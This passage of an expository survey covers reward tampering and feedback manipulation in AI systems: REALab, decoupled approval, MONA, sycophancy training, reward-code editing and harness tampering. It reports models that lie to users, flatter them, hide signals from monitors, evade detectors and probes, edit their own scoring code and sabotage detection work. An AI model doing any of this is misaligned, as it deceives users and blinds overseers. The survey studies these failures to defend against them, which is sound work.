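$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

The AI picks a qualifying policy that cannot be made better for one state of mind without becoming worse for another. A tutor can pass this test if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them. With Bob, only inaction passes, because his past self and the self he could become disagree about every other policy.

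Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance caution, which may leave an AI doing nothing, against reliance on contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their evidence is a set of small constructed examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users. The AI in these examples is assumed to know every possible preference and how each one changes, so better learning alone would not resolve the conflicts. The formal structure may not settle which influence is acceptable either, because the same influence can seem welcome if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

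*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers a person who gives different answers to the same moral question at different times. The change may reflect deliberation, in which case an AI should usually follow the later answer, or it may be random variation that the AI should smooth out. Designers need to know what caused the change to tell which it is, much as a counterfactual goal needs a correct causal model. A soup campaign that persuades the owner with good arguments would be hard to classify under either approach.

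People also have preferences about being influenced. Carroll and colleagues' model can express these preferences only indirectly, and the researchers suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one state of mind to another. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of survey respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

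*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns one such preference into a limit on how far and how fast an AI may shift what a person wants. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, then caps both the total difference over time and the difference at each step. This allows gradual influence without anyone having to judge every change. However, a cap strict enough to stop the soup campaign might also slow cookery lessons that the owner would be glad to have had. The baseline depends on the setting. For a household assistant, it might be minimal intervention. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor, who also changes what students want.

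## Experiments with simulated agents

An agent that learns by trial and error exploits only the opportunities it finds to raise its score, while a perfectly rational agent exploits all of them. Experiments can show which opportunities a learning agent finds, but only if the simulation lets the agent interfere with its own feedback, and most do not. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' Q-learning agent could choose which parent to ask about its career but could not alter the answer. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, so that agents could interfere with their feedback.

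### Feedback stored in blocks

In REALab, the agent gets its feedback from a pair of blocks in the room instead of receiving a reward directly from the simulator. It reads the distance between the blocks along one axis as a number. A feedback program writes each new number by moving one of the blocks, but the agent can also push, carry or throw both.

If the agent shoves the block that the program moves, only the next reading is wrong, because the program then puts that block back in place. The program measures from the original position of the other block, the base, so if the agent drags the base three units away from the first block, every later reading is 3 too high.

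In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode (a single run of the task), so the best plan is to gather the small apples before opening the door. The researchers count the apples in the simulator, so they know the true score whatever the blocks show.

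Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, and Kumar and colleagues compare three of them. The reward learner's blocks showed the points it had just earned. It ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and moved them, because this changed the reading far more than any apple did.

The value-advice learner's blocks showed how good its latest action was, including later consequences. This agent gathered apples until its route passed close to a block, then picked the block up and carried it around. The imitation learner's blocks showed a code for what a skilled demonstrator would do. This agent left the blocks alone and gathered apples, though it scored somewhat below the demonstrator.

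All three agents got their feedback from blocks they could move, so their behaviour differed because each learning rule used that feedback differently. The reward learner added up readings over the whole episode, which made a long walk to the blocks worthwhile. The value-advice learner tried to maximise each reading separately, so it had no reason to approach a distant block. The imitation learner treated each reading as a code for an action to copy, so it had no reason to prefer high readings. It could in principle have jammed the blocks so that the demonstrator always seemed to take the same easy action, but it did not.

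The imitation learner had no apparent incentive to tamper with its evidence, but the evidence was still unreliable. An appendix by Uesato and colleagues reports that when imitation learners read the demonstrations from blocks, one version earned about half its usual score and another about a quarter. The researchers mainly blame the design of the blocks. Random movements often knocked the blocks out of place for a whole episode, and the agent then copied the wrong actions.

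### Asking about a different action

The value-advice learner asks about the action it is taking, and that action may change the answer. One remedy would be for the agent to describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a rating before acting, but someone would then have to rate every step in real time. Uesato and colleagues propose a method called decoupled approval, which does not require waiting. Approval is a rating of how good an action would be, given its long-term consequences. At each step the agent does the following:

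1. It draws an action at random from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy and asks the supervisor about that one.
3. It reads the answer, which the action it carried out may have corrupted.
4. It adjusts its policy using this answer as a score for the action it asked about.

The method comes with a guarantee if the corruption has the form

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s$$

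where $d$ is the honest answer, $k$ is the question and $s$ is the state in which the answer arrives. Each state may add any fixed amount $c_s$ to the answers, but it must add the same amount whatever the question.

The short proof concerns policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ directly. The expression $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction of adjustment that makes action $k$ more likely. The learner moves in that direction by an amount proportional to the score. If the honest approval is $\delta(s,k)$ and the action carried out leads to state $s'$, the average adjustment is

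$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into two separate averages because the agent drew $k$ independently of the action that led to $s'$. The second of these averages is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1:

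$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The corruption therefore drops out, and the average adjustment is the one that honest answers would have produced.

Suppose approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to every score.

| Action carried out | Score if the agent asks about working | Score if the agent asks about tampering |
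|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

A standard approval learner always queries the action it has just taken, so it compares 1 with 10 and learns to tamper. The decoupled learner receives all four scores. If it currently tampers with probability $q$, the average score is $1 + 10q$ for working and $10q$ for tampering, so working scores 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

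This agent learns to maximise the scores it reads from a channel it can influence, and its objective contains no hidden goal. Under the stated assumption, it still has no motive to tamper with the channel. The relocation argument therefore has an exception that does not depend on the latent-goal argument. Uesato and colleagues think their method has a practical advantage over agents that infer a hidden reward, because it does not need accurate probabilities over possible goals, which are hard to get from neural networks.

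### Where the guarantee fails

The action an agent takes and the action it asks about can be drawn independently at every step and still become correlated over a training run. In the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, an agent that comes to favour tampering both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so its questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated answers. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers to questions the agent rarely asks.

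Each version ran 100 times on the example with scores of 1, 0 and an extra 10. With the correction, the agent rated working above tampering on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 per cent of runs. It reached that threshold in 15 per cent of runs without the correction, and in none with standard approval Q-learning.

No such correction helps if the corruption depends on the question. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. The average score for working is always 1, while the average for tampering is $10q$, where $q$ is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. An agent that starts out tampering less than 10 per cent of the time learns to tamper even less, but one that starts out above 10 per cent learns to tamper more.

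Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method could still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose them, which fits the 10 per cent threshold here. The problem matters for assistants because persuasion often changes how a person rates some actions and not others. A household robot that convinces its owner that tinned soup is delicious raises her rating of serving soup without changing her rating of sweeping the floor.

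The method also needs accurate approval. The supervisor must predict an action's consequences, often without ever observing them, because the agent queries the supervisor about actions it might not take.

### Scores on Unlock Door

In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards and was not designed to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number in the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number the program had written.

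| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward learner with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent received its rewards directly and gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough measure of accidental knocks. The decoupled policy-gradient learner tampered no more than this. Decoupling cut tampering by more than the variation between training runs, which was under 3 percentage points for these agents. However, it raised the policy-gradient learner's score only from 13.4 to 13.7, which is too small a change to mean much, especially with only two training runs per agent.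 Most of the improvement over the reward learner came from using approval and looking only one step ahead.

Results from a second task, in which agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones, support the same conclusion. The simulated supervisor in this task had learned to penalize tampering. Policy-gradient learners tampered in 1 per cent of episodes with or without decoupling, while the reward learner tampered in 68 per cent.

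Decoupling mattered more when tampering was hard to avoid. In 1,000 small, randomly generated environments where the corruption was larger than the rewards, the decoupled policy-gradient learner always earned more than 80 per cent of the supervisor's return. The standard approval learner did so in 35 per cent of them.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It could penalise the agent and end the episode. When the researchers tested it on a reward learner that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained with the detector as part of its reward learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and nudging each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46 per cent of episodes.

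### One step of optimisation with foresight

Google DeepMind researchers later used approval against tampering that takes several steps to set up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted learning with far-sighted ratings, which they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For each action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

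where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

Suppose the household robot could buy tape today and use it tomorrow to cover the camera with a photograph. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the purchase because it leads to tomorrow's high score. Under MONA, the reward for the purchase depends only on how the owner rates it today, and she has no reason to approve of the tape unless she sees a good use for it. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still have an incentive to influence the present rating.

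One of the three environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both into the hole and receive an observed reward of 1 for each. The true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so pushing in both yields an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, before a penalty of 0.01 per step. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the total penalty is at most 0.5, which is less than the observed reward for the second box.

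Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera, while the one-step MONA agent pushed in a single box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably, but some planning lengths still gave good results without tampering. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training made it stop. Since this agent had already learned to block the camera, MONA must have removed the reward for doing so, not just kept the agent from discovering it.

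The other two environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and last two steps each. In one, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model began to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for instance, it used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model received a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told both models to program badly so that training had room to improve them.

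In the remaining environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always predicted it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

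With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its results.

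### What one-step learning leaves open

The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent then learned once more to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because this steered the copy's decision.

Rating actions in advance, as MONA does, conflicts with Silver and Sutton's proposal to base rewards on measured consequences. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained this way may miss good strategies its overseer does not understand. They say MONA would have made it difficult for the Go program AlphaGo to learn a move that top players at first took for a blunder.

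MONA also does not prevent tampering that earns reward in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could still flatter the person who rates its reply. The approval learners in REALab also looked only one step ahead, and they still seized blocks within reach. Decoupling targets this kind of immediate tampering, so it addresses a different part of the problem from MONA.

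Whether tampering is single-step or multi-step depends on what counts as a step. If "organise the kitchen" is one step, a robot could buy the tape and cover the camera in that step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but they don't know how small these would have to be for an agent far more capable than people. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could usually still detect and correct bad behaviour.

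### Assistance games with many goals

Neither method gives the agent a hidden goal to infer, so neither tests the latent-goal argument directly. *AssistanceZero* does give its agent a hidden goal, and trains it at scale in a Minecraft house-building game. The simulator calculates the reward from the hidden plan, giving both players 1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant's neural network predicts the plan and the human's next move, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible actions.

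The assistant reduced the number of building actions by a simulated human from 200 to 158 on plans it had not seen in training, and raised the completed share of the house from about 71 to 80 per cent. People who built with a later version rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

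The experiment also provides evidence about observation models. One simulated human was roughly noisily rational and predicted real players' moves poorly. It completed 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25 per cent. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players completed 26 per cent and predicted real players' moves much better. The researchers used this model to train the later assistant.

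However, the assistant in this game receives an exact record of the human's moves and cannot forge a move or alter the score. It can influence what the human does next, since both build in the same world, but deceiving itself about the human's plan would only lead it to place the wrong blocks. The game therefore shows that an agent can infer complicated goals from behaviour, but does not test whether it would still do so if it could tamper with the evidence.

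Changing the objective could give the assistant a different motive to interfere. While testing another learning method, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed. They warned that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

In the simulation by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant could interfere by hiding products from a user, but it could not falsify its own record of her choices. Kumar and colleagues had hoped others would try assistance games, among other designs, in REALab. A fuller test of the latent-goal argument would combine the two by having an assistant infer a complicated goal from evidence stored in an object it can move. It would also need observation models that are wrong about what happens when the assistant moves the object.

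*AssistanceZero* suggests training chatbots in a similar way, with a second language model judging whether the chatbot has completed a task that only the simulated user and the judge know. The chatbot would then gain nothing by fooling the user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge, because it would be learning from the judge's verdict.

### What a known true reward can show

Because the researchers set the true reward, they can tell an agent that succeeds from one that only appears to. They can also disprove a general claim with a single counterexample, as they did with the imitation learner and the tampering detector.

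Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", a programmers' term for a small check on one part of a program. An agent that tampers with REALab's blocks should worry anyone who plans to give it more important feedback, but an agent that leaves them alone may still tamper elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab does not fully satisfy their assumption about corruption, so their good results go somewhat beyond their proof. However, the blocks can shift every later reading by a fixed amount but cannot permanently raise the answer to just one question, as a persuasive assistant could.

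The true reward also helped produce the successes. Uesato and colleagues' simulated supervisor had learned from it, and the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The Minecraft assistant learned to predict plans from practice games in which the plan was available from the simulator. The designers of a household robot could not train it this way on its owner's goals, because no program can look them up.

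The tampering rates also don't predict how often other systems would tamper. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents that rarely came near the blocks never learned that moving them brought reward. An agent in REALab can collect every apple without knowing that the blocks exist, but a personal assistant has to understand how people respond to what it does, and that knowledge could also help it influence their feedback.

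## Tests on language models and observations of deployed systems

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it picks up some information about how people respond before anyone gives it a task. Developers then train it further on people's ratings or on scores that programs calculate. Controlled experiments show what a model can learn from a given signal when researchers deliberately give it a chance to exploit that signal. Records from products in use show what has happened without such a setup, but they rarely include a comparison case, and nobody can check them against what the users really wanted.

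### Ratings from simulated users

Companies can save money by training chatbots on users' thumbs-up clicks instead of ratings from paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users might. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four kinds of setting.

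In one setting, the user asks for a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rate it well if it agrees, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to endorse extreme political opinions and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice when users were undecided. These changes took only a few rounds of training.

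Because few real people would rate a therapist highly for encouraging a drug habit, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with most users rating sensibly and a minority rewarding harmful agreement. Even when the minority was 2 per cent, the model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and agree with them harmfully, while giving the others appropriate advice. In most runs, the descriptions of the minority hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints.

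The model singles out vulnerable users because doing so earns the highest average rating. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and that 98% of users give one only for sound advice, while the vulnerable 2% give one only for encouragement. Sound advice for everyone then averages 0.98, and encouragement for everyone averages 0.02. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest sound advice averages 1. That is only 0.02 more than sound advice for everyone, so a developer watching the average rating would hardly notice the change.

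Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The therapist stayed harmful but did better on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They also used another model to remove harmful-looking conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from inventing bookings, but the assistant began talking users out of travelling instead.

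These users were built to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a model would learn from their ratings but doesn't measure how common such people are. Paid annotators are harder to exploit because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. Because the conversations lasted only one or two turns, the one-step learning used in MONA would not have prevented most of this exploitation by itself.

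### Ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used its memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not quantify each change's contribution.

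Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had helped to train the model, so it was a poor check on whether the training had worked.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the mistake on too much focus on short-term feedback. As in the soup campaign, whether the episode involved tampering depends on what the clicks should convey. A person who enjoys flattery and clicks thumbs-up has reported her enjoyment accurately. Her click is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the conversation did her good. The episode also doesn't show that the model was trying to collect clicks, since training may have just strengthened a style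 that people approved of.

Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, show a similar gap between approval and benefit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for the risk that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

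The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers received a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or judgements in ways that went against their own values. These conversations often contained signs of regret. Users can therefore report a harm they notice through their ratings, but a false belief also affects the judgement they use to rate the conversation. Lang and colleagues' evaluator had the same difficulty with hidden error messages.

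This evidence is observational. People chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The classifiers also make mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a controlled test of a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer, which they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, designed to invite disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the preference model scored highest, from larger and larger samples, barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the raw clicks might suggest, but it did not reliably screen them out either.

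At Meta, a second measurement showed a training failure that was not visible in the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the chatbot more, but a training algorithm cannot maximise use directly. Annotators therefore compared pairs of replies, and a reward model was trained on their choices, using the noisily rational formula, to score each reply. Such a model can be accurate for replies like those the annotators compared and badly wrong for others.

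The reward model scored version 12's replies higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user traffic, against 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. A comparison on internal traffic gave only 43.7 per cent. In a seven-day trial with real users, one measure of use stayed almost level and the other, engagement depth, fell by 2.9 per cent, after rising by 18.2 per cent with the previous version. Meta then set a ceiling of 65 per cent on new versions' win rate under the reward model, reasoning that a higher rate suggested training had gone beyond what the reward model could score reliably.

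Nothing in this episode altered a channel, so it is more like the example of the dishes in the oven than that of the photograph in front of the camera. Meta noticed the problem because it had kept a measurement that the training algorithm did not maximise directly. That measurement is also a proxy, since a person can spend more time with a chatbot than she would like.

Nie and colleagues also tried to predict users' clicks but decided against using the predictions directly as rewards. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. They rarely clicked after a clarifying question, so it favoured long answers over questions. Such questions help an assistant that is uncertain about the user's goal, but this signal would have trained it to stop asking them.

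### Scores that programs calculate

A model cannot flatter a program that tests code, but it may be able to bypass or change the program. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild gaming would lead to tampering with the reward itself. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with political flattery and progressing to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

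The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent). In seven of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without the special training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The experiment showed that such a progression is possible, but, as Williams and colleagues point out, it took a carefully designed sequence of tasks and the tampering was very rare.

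Cheating was far more frequent in a later study that used realistic training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat at programming, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on some of the company's own coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its coding scores, for example by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

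Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept cheating. Two models can exploit the same score yet develop different dispositions, which fits the claim that a trained agent need not pursue its training signal. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in one evaluation seemed driven mainly by finding out how the scorer worked.

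Cheating by a deployed model is harder to interpret, because the model normally receives no reward for fulfilling a customer's request. A model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code may have been rewarded for similar tricks in training. It may also have learned a general tendency to finish tasks by any means, from training in which no trick ever worked. Only the first explanation involves a compromised reward channel, and closing loopholes in the score would address only that cause.

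Some research systems can rewrite the code that scores them. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its own harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, runs its tests and records the results. After each round, the system compares the variants and decides which to keep. In terms of Kumar and colleagues' model, the agent may edit the corruption function. One change was mostly harmless but contained two lines that replaced the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0.

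In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in runs that the developers of five systems had made public. To find a reliable auditor, they first planted pairs of edits in real harness changes. Each pair had one tampering edit and one harmless edit, with the same location and apparent purpose. They chose the language model GPT 5.6 Luna, which found 74.9 per cent of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. In the real runs, it found the following.

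| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case because it edits its research workspace rather than its own harness. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concerned the code that evaluates results. At the end of a run, the best HyperAgents agent had an average of 5.2 findings, either inherited from its ancestors or introduced by its own edits, and the best DGM agent had 3.5. Some had persisted since the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

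These percentages don't measure how often agents wirehead, because Wang and colleagues define harness tampering by what an edit does, regardless of what the agent intended or whether its score rose. Their categories include incomplete sets of results and records attributed to the wrong source, both of which may be ordinary programming errors.

The auditor's mistakes also affect the measured rates. If each iteration contained ten harmless edits and the auditor had a 6.3 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would report tampering in about 48 per cent of clean iterations. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than twins written to resemble tampering, and the auditor also misses about a quarter of the planted cases, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. The audit is therefore better evidence that such edits occur and survive selection than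 of how often they occur.

### When every sensor agrees

Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements to make it look as if a good result was achieved when it wasn't. For example, if a camera, a scale under the shelf and the fridge's stock counter all indicate that there is milk, either there is milk or something has made all three readings false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem of distinguishing these cases into a test for language models.

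They built four collections of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. Let $x$ be the description of a case, $m_1,\dots,m_k$ the measurements and $z$ the real outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A detector has to estimate

$$P(z = 1 \mid x,\; m_1 = \dots = m_k = 1)$$

which is a posterior for a hidden variable. Training a model to predict the measurements does not settle it, for the same reason that Cohen and colleagues' agent cannot separate the box from the camera.Extra information can break the tie between a real outcome and a faked one. The designers may have some trusted cases in which they know that nobody tampered. Cases in which the sensors disagree also help, since these may be failed attempts at tampering. Roger and colleagues' techniques did better than simple methods on most of the collections, but they fell short of the best possible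 performance.

The hope behind this work is that the model already makes the distinction internally. To predict that a photograph will fool the camera but not the scale, a model has some reason to represent the photograph and the milk differently. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a neural network. If $h$ is the list of those numbers at some point in the network, a linear probe computes

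$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. A system rewarded for a high $p$ would be maximising its own estimate that there is milk instead of the camera's reading. This is the nearest practical counterpart of an objective over hidden variables, and it resembles Everitt and colleagues' proposal to base rewards on an agent's beliefs. It also has the pointers problem, because the probe may pick out something that merely accompanied milk in the labelled examples.

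Probes have worked well on the related task of detecting deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to recognise when the language model Llama 3.3 70B was being deceptive (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies in their tests. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. Their task was also easier in one respect than detecting tampering would be, because nobody had trained the model to evade the probe.

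If developers reward a model for satisfying a probe, the probe becomes another intent channel. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on coding tasks where models could cheat. During reinforcement learning, some models' internal representations drifted until the probe no longer detected the cheating, even when the probe played no part in the reward. When the researchers penalised cheating that the probe detected, some models learned to add justifications that stopped the probe from detecting it. Combining a strong penalty with a limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point could produce honest models.

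The drift resembles Everitt and colleagues' example of a model that changes how it encodes its confidence about milk. Their Claim 9 concerns an agent's motives and does not show that a training algorithm will preserve the encoding. An internal reading can therefore become wrong even if the agent does nothing to change it, and developers would need fresh labelled cases to detect the error.

### What the training signal leaves untested

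Most of the models in these studies learned from the signal itself, whereas the latent-goal argument concerns an agent that infers what produced the signal. If the booking assistant always claims success, the user is as likely to click thumbs-up without a ticket as with one. An agent that infers the cause of the click would treat it as uninformative, like the pan on the hob when the cupboard door is jammed.

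An assistant that wanted her to have a ticket and understood this would gain nothing by lying to get her click. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the training algorithm used that click to make the lie more likely. The studies of ratings and scores are good evidence that these channels are vulnerable to manipulation and that training on them can favour exploiting them, but they hardly test an agent whose objective is something other than high ratings or scores. The work on probes comes closer, but it has mostly tested whether a hidden variable can be read, not whether a capable agent can safely pursue it.

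Language models have one source of evidence about human goals that they could not have influenced, which is text written before they first acted. The causal argument does not apply to this text, just as it does not apply to the household robot's January recordings. The text includes complaints, advice and quarrels about what people owe one another, from which a model can learn that someone who asks for a ticket wants to travel, not just to hear that she can.

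What a model has learned from text does not reliably govern its behaviour after further training. Williams and colleagues' model mostly behaved well at first but became more harmful after a few rounds of training on exploitable ratings. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful. The first model still gave good advice to users who would reward it, so the training had not simply erased what it had learned about good advice. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

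MacDiarmid and colleagues got similarly uneven results when they tried to repair their cheating model. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. Safety training on a wider variety of situations was more effective, and so was preventing the cheating.
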